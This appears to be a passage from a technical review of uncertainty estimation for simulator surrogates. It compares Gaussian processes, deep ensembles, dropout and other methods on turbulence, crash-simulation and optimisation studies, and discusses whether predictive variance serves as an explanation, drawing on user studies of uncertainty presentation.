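In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested whether dropout variance rises where data are missing. They took noisy data from a wavy function of one input, left a gap between −0.5 and 0.5, and fitted a GP, a Bayesian neural network and a dropout network to 15, 50 or 150 points. They sampled the Bayesian network's weights with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

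The intervals of the GP and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. The same pattern appeared with two inputs and a hole in the middle of the data, where the dropout network made large errors but its variance did not rise. The GP needed 500 points and the dropout network 10,000 to fit the surrounding data about equally well.

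When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different random starts, the uncertainty rose in the gap. It looked even more like the GP's without dropout, so the useful part of the variance came from disagreement between the networks, as in a deep ensemble. These results support the shape of the GP's intervals but don't establish that their width was right.

### Turbulence closures inside and outside the training range

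In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on a problem with a known answer. A turbulence closure is a formula that approximates the effect of the small swirls a flow simulation cannot resolve. Their closure has two inputs, which measure how fast the fluid is stretching and rotating, and three outputs. Because the formula is quick to compute, they could use 80,000 training points and check the predictions at 490,000 others.

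The networks were small, with 963 weights each, and the deep ensemble had 40 of them. The two GPs were an exact GP with a squared-exponential kernel and a sparse GP that summarises the data with 1,000 points and uses a Matérn kernel of order 2.5. Grogan and colleagues say the exact GP had access to all the training data, which would mean 80,000 points, but they give no separate count for it and elsewhere describe exact GPs as impractical above 10,000 points. A fit to all 80,000 is still plausible, because they had time on two supercomputers.

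They first trained every model on the full range of inputs. They then divided the range into two regions, trained on only one and tested on both. The log-likelihoods below are totals in millions. A higher value means the model gave more probability to the true outputs.

| Model | Error, full range | Log-likelihood | Error, region A only | Log-likelihood | Error, region B only | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
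| Exact GP | 0.000021 | 10.8 | 0.018 | 3.6 | 0.028 | 4.4 |
| Sparse GP | 0.0017 | 6.1 | 0.021 | 4.1 | 0.059 | −8.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.00046 | 10.4 | 0.038 | 5.9 | 0.041 | 5.5 |
| Variational network | 0.00088 | 8.4 | 0.028 | 2.8 | 0.082 | 2.0 |
| Dropout | 0.00085 | 9.2 | 0.043 | −1,174 | 0.059 | −22,610 |

With the full range, the exact GP's error was $2.14\times10^{-5}$, about a twentieth of the ensemble's $4.59\times10^{-4}$, but its intervals were the worst calibrated of the five. The GP scored 0.40 and the ensemble 0.10 on a miscalibration measure much like the integrated absolute error, where 0 is perfect. The GP's log-likelihood implies a typical standard deviation of about 0.00027, about 12 times its error, so its intervals were far too wide.

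When the models had seen only one region, the exact GP still had the smallest error, but the ensemble had the better log-likelihood both times. The log-likelihood is totalled over both regions, so a model can gain as much from narrow, accurate intervals where it has data as from suitably wide ones where it has none. A better total therefore doesn't show that the ensemble's uncertainty was better outside the training range. Grogan and colleagues describe the ensemble as overconfident outside region A and the two GPs as more robust there.

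The test outside region B revealed a different weakness of the GP. Its uncertainty, like that of every other method except the ensemble, grew with distance from the training data, but the largest errors were not at the farthest inputs. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the location of the errors more closely, although it was too small near the boundary. Disagreement between networks can reflect the shape of the function they have learned, whereas a GP's variance with fixed hyperparameters cannot.

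Dropout did extremely badly because it assigned almost no uncertainty to some very wrong predictions. Its dropout rate was only 0.1%. With 40 hidden units, about 96% of the repeated predictions would use every unit, so the spread had to come from the other 4%. A higher rate might have done better, but the user has to choose the rate.

Grogan and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles are the best of these methods overall, but for a problem with tens of thousands of data points that were easy to generate. Most GP surrogates are trained on about a hundred computationally intensive runs, and they did not test ensembles on so few.

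### A crash simulation with two contradictory answers

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, used 90 simulations of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The inputs were the thicknesses of the beam's two parts. A network with about six million weights predicted the movement of 13,882 points on the beam at 101 time steps. Chavare trained a ten-member ensemble and a dropout network, but no GP, on 85 of the simulations and tested them on the other five.

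The test concerned one point on the front of the beam, which the impact pushes back by about 180 mm. Chavare measured coverage over the time steps, with a band of two standard deviations on each side of the prediction, so it should be about 95%. Three of the five test runs had a thickness beyond the stated design range:

| Test run | Within stated range | Ensemble coverage | Ensemble band width | Dropout coverage | Dropout band width |
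|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 5% | 2.4 mm | 100% | 14.5 mm |
| 37 | Yes | 6% | 3.7 mm | 100% | 14.3 mm |
| 33 | No | 67% | 11.1 mm | 100% | 14.1 mm |
| 5 | No | 67% | 11.1 mm | 100% | 12.6 mm |
| 83 | No | 65% | 10.0 mm | 100% | 15.3 mm |

On average, the ensemble's uncertainty intervals contained the true value at 42.2% of time steps, and dropout's did at 100%. The ensemble was more accurate, with an average error of 2.9% over the whole beam compared with 4.5% for dropout. Its coverage was worst within the design range, where an engineer would expect to trust it most.

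The ensemble's wider bands came mainly from one badly trained member. Nine of the ten networks had errors of about 2.5% and made similar predictions. The tenth had an error of 6.7%, and its predictions diverged from the others on the three runs beyond the design range. Chavare kept it because occasional poor training is normal for the method. Without it, the bands on those runs would have been narrower and coverage probably even lower.

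Chavare calls the dropout bands well calibrated and conservative, but five runs cannot establish that. Errors at neighbouring time steps are closely related, so the 505 checks amount to far fewer independent ones. Perfect coverage may also mean that the bands were too wide. Over the five runs, the width of the dropout bands was almost uncorrelated with prediction error (0.03). The ensemble's bands were much too narrow, but they were wider on the less accurate runs, with a correlation of 0.83, although the badly trained member raised both the ensemble's width and its average error.

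Dropout succeeded in the crash study but failed in the turbulence study, and the dropout rates partly explain the difference. In the crash study, the network learned a separate rate for each layer. Chavare presents the method as free of hyperparameters, but the training objective included a term that pushes the rates towards one half, and Chavare set its strength in advance. All the rates started at 0.10 and ended between 0.08 and 0.14, so the width of the bands still depended on the user's choices.

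### The error that all members share

An ensemble can be confidently wrong because its members make the same mistake. Write the prediction of member $m$ as

$$f_m(x)=f(x)+b(x)+e_m(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the true output, $b(x)$ is the error that all members share, and $e_m(x)$ is the part that differs between them. The shared error cancels when the engineer compares the members with one another, so their spread depends only on the $e_m$. In crash run 16, the band was 2.4 mm wide, so a shared error of just over 1.2 mm was enough to put the true displacement outside it. Adding members would give a better estimate of the spread but leave the shared error unchanged.

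The ensemble members are likely to share errors because they have the same architecture, data and training procedure. For example, if that procedure favours smooth functions, every member will tend to flatten the same sharp peak.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that estimates of epistemic uncertainty are "fundamentally incomplete" for two reasons. One is that they leave out bias, the systematic error that would remain if one could average over many datasets and training attempts. The other is that they include only part of the variation around that average. For a prediction $\hat y$, the variation has two sources:

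$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)=\mathbb E_{D}\big[\operatorname{Var}_\gamma(\hat y\mid D)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_\gamma[\hat y\mid D]\big)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset and $\gamma$ stands for the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. A deep ensemble trains every member on the same data, so its spread estimates the first term and omits the second.

Jiménez and colleagues trained neural networks on data simulated from a function of one input that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and varies slowly on the right, where there is a lot. They used 20 simulated datasets, with ten random starts for each, and measured the total variation across the networks. An ensemble trained on a single dataset showed much less variation.

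On the left, the ensemble also failed to learn the oscillations. Its members agreed on the wrong curve, so the epistemic uncertainty was low. Each network also overestimated the noise, because its errors looked like noise. An engineer would conclude that more data could not help in the region where it would help most. Potter and colleagues' noise estimates carry the same risk.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. The crash study supports both recommendations for ensembles. The dropout bands in the same study may have been too wide, which would mean that a reported uncertainty does not always underestimate the error.

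### Whether GPs escape the charge

A GP's variance includes bias, but only as much as its kernel predicts. In the earlier example with a single noisy run, the predictive variance was 0.5. Half of it came from variation between repeats, and the other half was the squared bias, averaged over the true values the prior allows.

Repeated runs of a noise-free deterministic simulator give the same data, and the GP formula involves no random starting weights. With fixed hyperparameters, both terms in the formula of Jiménez and colleagues are therefore zero, so by their definition the surrogate's whole error is bias. The GP still reports a positive variance at inputs between the runs, and all of this variance is the squared error expected under the kernel.

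This allowance can be much too small for a particular function. In the single-run example, a true value of 3 gives a squared bias of 2.25, nine times the GP's allowance of 0.25. A GP whose kernel is too smooth will flatten sharp peaks, as one did in Hadji and Szabó's simulations, and a network might do the same.

A Bayesian neural network with exact posterior samples would also include the bias its prior predicts. In practice, though, an engineer can read a GP's assumptions from a kernel with a few settings, while it is not obvious what a prior over thousands of weights implies about the simulator's output. In *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023) fitted Bayesian networks to the same four points and found that the uncertainty between those points changed markedly with the number of layers, their width and the prior variance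 of the weights.

### Learning the error from observed errors

*GeoQ* addresses bias differently, by predicting the surrogate's error from errors already recorded. Nguyen and colleagues divide the data into clusters. For each cluster, they train a temporary surrogate on the rest of the data and record its errors on that cluster. A second network then learns how quickly errors grow with distance from known points, and in which directions. The error estimate at a new input is the error at one or more nearby known points plus a correction from this network. The correction is chosen so that the true error should stay below the estimate about 95% of the time.

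They compared this method with a GP, dropout, an ensemble and a conformal band of fixed width. For the GP, dropout and the ensemble, the error estimate was 1.96 standard deviations. They tested the GP on two of their four problems. One was the Forrester function, a standard test function with one input. The surrogates trained on 1,200 points in the middle half of the input range and predicted over the whole range. The other was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves. There, each surrogate predicted the next state from the current one, then used its own prediction as the next input, for up to 600 steps.

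| Measure | GP | Dropout | Ensemble | Conformal | GeoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester: coverage | 100% | 15% | 49% | 49% | 80% |
| Forrester: correlation with true error | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | – | 0.99 |
| Waves: coverage | 72% | 71% | 72% | 84% | 87% |
| Waves: correlation with true error | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

On the Forrester function, the GP's perfect coverage comes partly from better predictions. Its relative error was 0.09, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for the neural surrogates. The function is smooth, which suits the squared-exponential kernel. Outside the training range, the function bends sharply, while networks of the type used here continue in straight lines, so all members of an ensemble are likely to err in the same direction. Their disagreement rose closely with the error (correlation 0.98) but was far too small.

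The wave problem allows a fairer comparison of the uncertainty estimates, because the GP's relative error of 0.43 was close to the ensemble's 0.45. The GP's uncertainty matched the pattern of the errors better than any other method's, but its coverage was no better than that of dropout or the ensemble. The two methods that learn from observed errors, GeoQ and conformal prediction, had higher coverage than the GP.

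GeoQ also checks whether a new input resembles the cases it learned from. For the Forrester function, 58% of the test inputs passed this check, and the error estimates covered all of them. The check is useful because the method can only learn how errors grow over distances that occur in its data, so its estimate at more remote inputs is an extrapolation too.

### Surrogates for optimisation and problems with many inputs

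Bayesian optimisation tests uncertainty estimates indirectly, by whether they lead the search to good inputs. In 2023 Li and colleagues compared GPs with many kinds of Bayesian neural network on standard test functions and six practical problems. No surrogate won consistently. Among networks that treat all their weights as uncertain, those sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generally did best, and often did about as well as GPs. Linearised networks did poorly on the standard test functions with a single objective. Deep ensembles often stopped at clearly worse solutions, but improved greatly when the search could make many more evaluations. Li and colleagues attribute the ensembles' poor results in shorter searches to the small amount of data.

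They also built hybrid surrogates that took the prediction from one model and the uncertainty from another. The sampled networks often predicted better than GPs, but the GPs had better uncertainty estimates. The hybrids are useful evidence for the GP's variance because they separate it from the GP's accuracy. "Better" here means that the search found better solutions, which can happen even if the intervals have the wrong coverage.

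GPs did much worse on problems with many inputs, partly because their kernels depend on the distance between points. Suppose a squared-exponential kernel has a length scale of 1 for every input, and two points are chosen at random with each coordinate between 0 and 1. Their average squared distance is $d/6$ for $d$ inputs. At that distance, the correlation between their outputs is 0.85 with two inputs but 0.0002 with 100. With 100 inputs, almost every query is far from every run, so the variance is close to its prior value nearly everywhere and is little help in choosing the next run. Longer length scales would raise the correlations, but 100 of them are hard to estimate from few runs.

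An infinitely wide Bayesian neural network was the best surrogate in this study for problems with many inputs. As the layers of a network with random weights widen, its output approaches a GP whose kernel depends on the network's architecture. This surrogate is therefore also a GP, with an exact variance formula. Its kernel is non-stationary, measures similarity differently from the standard kernels and has no length scales to learn. The difficulty with many inputs therefore came more from the standard kernels than from GPs themselves.

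Fotias and Gaganis (2025) complicate even that conclusion in *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage*, which adapted the same procedure to storing carbon dioxide underground. This problem was harder, with four competing objectives and 961 inputs, most of them limits on what each of three wells could produce in successive 90-day periods. Over eight trials, an ordinary GP with a squared-exponential kernel gave a better average result than the infinitely wide network and all the other surrogates, although Fotias and Gaganis had expected the neural surrogates to win.

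Fotias and Gaganis note that their simulator overrides any production target that would break a pressure limit. Many settings may therefore lead to the same outcome, which could make the problem simpler than one would expect from its 961 inputs. The two studies also used different kernels for their standard GPs. On an easier problem with 16 inputs, the infinitely wide network found the best solution, while the GP stopped improving after three rounds. The number of inputs alone evidently does not determine which surrogate works best.

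### Computing cost and sparse approximations

With few runs, a GP is often the fastest way to get a variance. On the Forrester function, Nguyen and colleagues fitted the GP to 1,200 points in 20 seconds, while the ensemble took 400 seconds and GeoQ took 500. The order changes as the data grow. On the wave problem, with 4,000 training states and a separate GP for each of 64 outputs, the GPs took 158 minutes, the ensemble 45 and dropout 9. Nguyen and colleagues did not attempt a GP for their weather and shock-wave problems, whose outputs are whole maps or images at many time steps.

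The computing time of an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of runs, so going from 100 runs to the 80,000 points of the turbulence study multiplies the work by about 500 million. Memory use grows with the square of the number of runs. At 80,000 points, the covariance matrix alone would fill 51 gigabytes at standard precision, and the computer has to factor it again whenever the hyperparameters change.

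The computing time for an ensemble grows with the number of members. In the crash study, training ten networks took about ten hours on a fast graphics processor, and training the dropout network took 2.6 hours on a slower one. Dropout needed 50 passes through the network for each prediction, compared with ten for the ensemble. Both take negligible time compared with a long simulation, but the passes add up when an optimiser makes millions of predictions.

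Sparse GPs reduce the cost by summarising the data with $m$ inputs called inducing points. The method used in the turbulence study fits a normal distribution to the function's values at those points. If that distribution has covariance $S$, the predictive variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{sparse}}(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k_u^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf k_u+\mathbf a^\top S\,\mathbf a,\qquad \mathbf a=K_{uu}^{-1}\mathbf k_u,$$

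where $\mathbf k_u$ contains the covariances between the output at $x$ and those at the inducing points, and $K_{uu}$ the covariances among the latter. For $n$ runs, the cost is proportional to $nm^2$. With 80,000 runs and 1,000 inducing points, that is roughly a thousandth of the work of an exact fit.

The first two terms are the ordinary GP variance given noise-free runs at the $m$ inducing points, and the third cannot be negative, so the variance can't fall below the first two terms however many runs the engineer has. For example, with the earlier kernel, a length scale of 1 and noise-free runs at 0, 0.5 and 1, an exact GP has zero variance at 0.5. A sparse GP with inducing points only at 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at least 0.17 there, which is what an exact GP would have without the middle run.

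In the turbulence study, the log-likelihoods over the full range imply that the sparse GP's typical standard deviation was more than 20 times the exact GP's. Its error was 78 times the exact GP's. Grogan and colleagues attribute the high uncertainty to the difficulty of describing the whole input space with 1,000 points, although the different kernel may also have contributed. After training on region B alone, however, some of the sparse GP's errors were much larger than its estimated uncertainty, which made its log-likelihood far worse than the exact GP's.

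Sparse approximations also change what a high variance means. An engineer can trace high variance in an exact GP to a gap between runs, but in a sparse GP it may come from a gap between inducing points, in a region that already has plenty of runs. Another simulation there could do little to reduce the variance, while moving or adding an inducing point could reduce it without a new run.

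## Does a variance count as an explanation? Arguments and studies of people

A Gaussian process (GP) surrogate's predictive variance, together with the kernel and the positions of the runs, explains why the surrogate is uncertain, but not why it predicts a particular value. This uncertainty matches the real error only if the kernel suits the simulator. Researchers disagree about whether the variance counts as an explanation, and there is little evidence about how well people understand it. In one study, professionals ranked maps of GP variance last among five ways of presenting uncertainty.

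### Uncertainty as explanation, complement or separate task

Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Explainability Through Uncertainty*, classify uncertainty estimation as a technique of explainable artificial intelligence. They call it local, because every prediction gets its own estimate, and model-specific, because the calculation differs between kinds of model. Their case study uses neural networks, but they list GPs among the models that fit their framework. From earlier work they take six desirable properties of explanation techniques, and they argue that uncertainty estimates have three:

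- Trust: people can rely on a model's confident predictions more comfortably if it also flags the doubtful ones.
- Actionability: people can pass the doubtful cases to a human expert.
- Robustness: uncertainty grows as new cases drift away from the training data, so rejecting the most uncertain cases improves accuracy on the rest.

Thuy and Benoit leave fairness, privacy and causality to other techniques. The three properties they do claim concern usefulness, and a warning light that came on for bad predictions would have all of them without giving anyone a reason.

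In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give a reason for treating uncertainty as an explanation. They argue that ordinary explanations, such as attributions, describe the model's behaviour, which is less relevant where the model has seen little data. When a classifier's epistemic uncertainty is high, they would therefore replace the usual explanation with the statement "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". They call uncertainty "an explanation in itself", but they put more weight on its role as a complement to other explanations.

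In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) distinguish explainability, which provides reasons for a model's behaviour, from uncertainty, which helps people judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge it needs. They consider both to be forms of transparency, but say that a model with poorly calibrated uncertainty is not transparent, because its estimates give people false information. By this standard, the accurate but miscalibrated GPs in Pion and Vazquez's tests were not transparent, even though anyone could check the formula for their variance.

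Palar and colleagues warn against confusing explainability with uncertainty quantification, but they also list the GP's uncertainty among explainability methods, calling it inherent to the GP's probabilistic structure. Their two definitions of explanation don't resolve this tension. The weak one covers any analysis after training that reveals, even approximately, something about how a model's inputs relate to its outputs, and the strong one also requires the result to be meaningful to people.

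The variance may not meet even the weak definition. With fixed hyperparameters, it does not depend on the outputs, so a surrogate that rises with speed and one that falls with speed can have the same variance at every input. This supports another claim by Palar and colleagues, that people need further analysis to understand flexible models such as GPs.

### Explaining a prediction and explaining its uncertainty

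Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what needs explaining. In the earlier example, the surrogate has a length scale of 1, and noise-free runs at inputs 0 and 1 returned outputs of 1 and 2. At an input of 3, it predicts 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.99.

An engineer who asks why the prediction is 0.29 needs the weights on the two outputs, which are −0.11 and 0.20 and give $-0.11\times1+0.20\times2=0.29$. If the engineer asks why the standard deviation is so high, the answer is that the runs are far from the input being predicted and have reduced the variance only from 1 to 0.97.

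Antorán and colleagues treat explaining uncertainty as a separate task from explaining predictions. They developed CLUE because a neural network's uncertainty score doesn't show which inputs caused it. A GP's variance by itself is no more informative than the network's score, but an engineer can trace the variance back through an exact formula.

Far from the runs, a lack of data explains both the prediction and the uncertainty. At an input of 10, both weights are almost zero, so the surrogate predicts its prior mean whatever the outputs were. Zhu and colleagues' statement is then literally true of a GP. The statement explains less about a classifier, because a lack of data does not determine which class the classifier picks.

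### Testing one explanation

The engineer might report that the prediction at 3 is "unreliable here because no run lies within one length scale". A good explanation should answer a why-question, point to a contrast, and accurately reflect both the model and the actual error.

The report answers a why-question, which the figure of 0.99 alone does not. The engineer had to add the positions of the runs and the length scale to write it.

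It also implies a contrast with a closer run, since a run at 2 would reduce the variance at 3 from 0.97 to 0.52. The engineer can also compare inputs. At 0.5, which has a run half a length scale away on each side, the standard deviation is only 0.17.

An explanation is faithful to the model if it matches how the model works. The variance formula is exact, but the engineer's sentence simplifies it by mentioning only the nearest run. If the query is at 0 and the only run is at 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.84. With runs at −2.1, −1.1, 1.1 and 2.1, it is 0.58, although there is still no run within one length scale of the query. The same sentence describes both cases, so an engineer should use it as a summary and check it against the full formula.

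The word "unreliable" is harder to justify, because it concerns the actual error. If the simulator's output happens to be near 0.29 at 3, the prediction is accurate despite the high variance. Trusting a low variance is the more dangerous mistake, because a prediction can be badly wrong close to a run, as it was beside the spike in the earlier example. Holzenkamp and colleagues found that even where high variance accompanies large errors, the errors may have a bias that the variance does not reveal.

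The length scale can also reverse the explanation. If the modeller had set it to 4 instead of 1 and kept the prior variance at 1, the standard deviation at 3 would be 0.23 instead of 0.99, even with the same runs and simulator. The engineer would then report that the prediction was reliable because the nearest run was half a length scale away.

The engineer could more defensibly say, "The surrogate's uncertainty estimate is high here because, under this kernel, the runs carry little information about this input." This explains the variance without claiming anything about the error. To call the prediction unreliable, the engineer also needs evidence that the kernel is suitable, such as good coverage on new runs near that input.

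### Using uncertainty to filter other explanations

Even if the variance is not an explanation, it might show which other explanations to trust. For classifiers, Zhu and colleagues propose rejecting all explanations where epistemic uncertainty is high. Otherwise, they offer a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and a list of important inputs if it is low. A deterministic simulator has no aleatoric uncertainty, so the only options are to reject the explanation or list the important inputs.

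They tested the rule on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, but their evidence for rejection is mainly curves showing how many explanations each threshold would reject, along with single worst cases. In a dataset on types of glass, for example, SHAP attributed the most uncertain prediction mainly to barium content and refractive index. A plot of those two measurements showed that the sample was far from all the training data. The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often rejected explanations are bad or how many good ones the rule rejects.

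Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured this more directly. They wanted to avoid spending computing time on unstable explanations, so they added small random changes to the inputs of classifiers and checked whether an explanation still ranked the inputs in the same order of importance. Their score, Kendall's $\tau$, is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed.

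The researchers divided the cases in each of three datasets into groups with low, medium and high epistemic uncertainty, then added the same amounts of noise to each group. For every dataset and noise level, SHAP rankings were most stable in the low group, slightly less stable in the medium group and much less stable in the high group.

They then counted an explanation as stable if $\tau$ was at least 0.7, and tested the effect of discarding a share of the most uncertain cases. The table shows the results of discarding half. The shares before filtering follow from the precision and recall they report.

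| Dataset | Stable before filtering | Stable after filtering | Stable explanations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 74% | 43% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

The filter worked well on the bean and rice data, but it also removed about two-fifths of the good explanations. It helped less on the wine data, where uncertainty varied less from case to case. With a neural network and LIME, the average $\tau$ on the wine data fell slightly after filtering, from 0.747 to 0.725.

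Mikriukov and colleagues also report that explanations were more faithful where uncertainty was low. When they replaced the inputs that SHAP ranked highest with typical values, predictions changed more for low-uncertainty cases. However, this may be because confident predictions start far from an even split between classes and so have more room to change. Replacing randomly chosen inputs in the same cases would help to separate the two possibilities. A second test checked whether explanations focused on real inputs or on noise, and the low-uncertainty cases did better on that too.

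Neither study tested GP surrogates of simulators, and all the tasks were classification, so the link between uncertainty and instability may not carry over. Far from the simulator runs, a GP's prediction is almost flat, so an attribution based on its slope would be close to zero and would stay there if the input changed slightly. This explanation would be stable but wrong if the simulator's output varied in that region. Engineers with a GP also have less need for an indirect signal, since integrated gradients and GP-SHAP can give each attribution its own variance.

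### Professionals shown maps of GP variance

In *Communicating uncertainties in spatial predictions of grain micronutrient concentration*, Chagumaira, Chimungu and colleagues (2021) asked people directly about a GP's variance. They used kriging to predict the concentration of selenium, an essential nutrient, in grain across Malawi and the Amhara region of Ethiopia. At workshops in both countries, they showed the resulting maps to 61 professionals: 12 agronomists, 25 soil scientists and 24 specialists in nutrition or health.

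Participants visited five posters in random order. Each poster had a map of predicted selenium alongside a different presentation of the uncertainty:

- the kriging variance
- the lower and upper limits of a 95% interval, on separate maps
- the probability that selenium exceeded a nutritional threshold
- the same probability in words such as "very likely"
- the same probability with pictographs, which show it as a proportion of symbols

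The participants read true statements, for instance that confidence in adequate selenium was greater at one marked place than at another, and judged how clearly each poster conveyed them. They also ranked the posters by how well they communicated uncertainty, with the pictographs coming first and the variance map last. The variance map was also the one participants most often said had not helped them understand the uncertainty. The ranking differed clearly from chance among all participants and among those in Malawi, but not among the Ethiopian participants alone.

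The interval maps did little better than the variance. Participants had to compare three maps to judge one place, which may have put them off. They generally found the probabilities clearer than either the variance or the intervals, although the advantage did not appear for every statement.

The comparison put the variance at a disadvantage. Chagumaira and colleagues had taken logarithms of the selenium data and could not convert the variance back to the original units, so it served only as a rough index of where uncertainty was high. An engineer, by contrast, would often see a standard deviation in the units of the simulator's output. The statements also concerned a threshold, as the probability maps did. More importantly, the study recorded opinions and did not test whether participants interpreted the maps correctly.

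A threshold probability is easier to act on, but it doesn't show why the outcome is in doubt. Suppose the booster needs a lift of at least 10 units. The probability of enough lift is 31% if the predicted lift is 9.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and also if it is 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1. In the first case the lift is known precisely and is close to the limit, while in the second it could be far above or below the limit. A ground crew might need only the probability, but an engineer planning more runs would also need the standard deviation.

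### Effects on trust, accuracy and understanding

Studies of other AI systems suggest that people benefit from having the uncertainty explained as well as reported. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* presents a method that divides a prediction's uncertainty among the inputs. In a study with medical experts, these explanations worked better than uncertainty scores alone, increasing the experts' confidence in correct predictions and reducing it in incorrect ones. This suggests that the score alone was not a sufficient explanation. The closest equivalent for a GP would be to show which input separates the query from the runs.

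Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE by asking machine learning students to predict only whether a network would be certain, not whether it would be right. An engineer could likewise learn to predict a GP's variance perfectly and still trust its worst predictions if the kernel was wrong.

Uncertainty estimates can affect people's accuracy too. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) discusses conformal classifiers, which give a person a set of possible answers instead of one. Studies it cites found that people do better when the sets are smaller. Sets tend to be larger for groups on which the classifier is less accurate, so people's decisions improve less for those groups. Raising coverage for such a group makes its sets even larger and further reduces the benefit.

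If intervals have a similar effect, widening an overconfident surrogate's intervals would make them better calibrated but less helpful for choosing between designs. Bhatt and colleagues describe a comparable problem in medicine. If 95% intervals for the stage of a breast cancer are so wide that they include early cancer for many healthy patients, doctors may override the model every time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a narrower interval, covering the middle half of the distribution, might suit that task better.

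People's sense of understanding a system is a poor guide to how well they understand it. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), participants predicted a system's behaviour and rated how predictable it seemed. Their ratings were related to their trust in the system, but not significantly to the accuracy of their predictions. The professionals' rankings of the selenium maps may have the same weakness, since a presentation that seems clear can still mislead.

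Explanations do not reliably correct misplaced trust either. *Understanding Uncertainties In Explainable AI*, a literature review, cites research in which people relied too much on unreliable systems and too little on dependable ones, even when given various kinds of explanation. It also reports that traditional explanation methods often leave out uncertainty.

### How people judge the predictability of functions

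Psychologists have used GPs to study how people judge uncertainty about functions. In *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues derived a measure of predictability from the GP's learning curve, which shows how the expected error falls with more observations. Schulz (2019) reports in *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"* that participants rated the predictability of functions that differed in smoothness, noise and number of observations. Smoothness affected the ratings more than noise or the number of observations did, as the learning curves predicted.

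This instinct is sound if the function really is smooth. But much of the smoothness an engineer sees in a plot of a surrogate comes from the kernel. If the kernel is too smooth, the same wrong assumption that lowers the variance may lead the engineer to judge the simulator's output to be predictable. Human judgement would then not be an independent check on the surrogate. Schulz and colleagues did not test this, because their participants judged functions, not a surrogate's output.

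*Uncertainty quantification and exploration-exploitation trade-off in humans* (2021) studies decisions rather than ratings. It uses GPs to analyse how people search for the best value of an unknown function, much as an engineer might search for the best design. It examines whether people balance expected improvement and uncertainty rationally or sometimes explore too much. As in Schulz and colleagues' work, the GP is a model of human judgement.

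None of these studies gave engineers a GP surrogate of a simulator and measured whether seeing its variance improved their decisions. Such an experiment could give every group the same predictions but show one group no uncertainty, another the standard deviation, and a third the standard deviation with the nearest runs and the length scales. Some problems should use a kernel that is too smooth, so that large errors occur where the variance is low. The researchers could measure whether the engineers ordered further runs where the errors were large, and whether the fuller explanation made them more cautious or only more confident.
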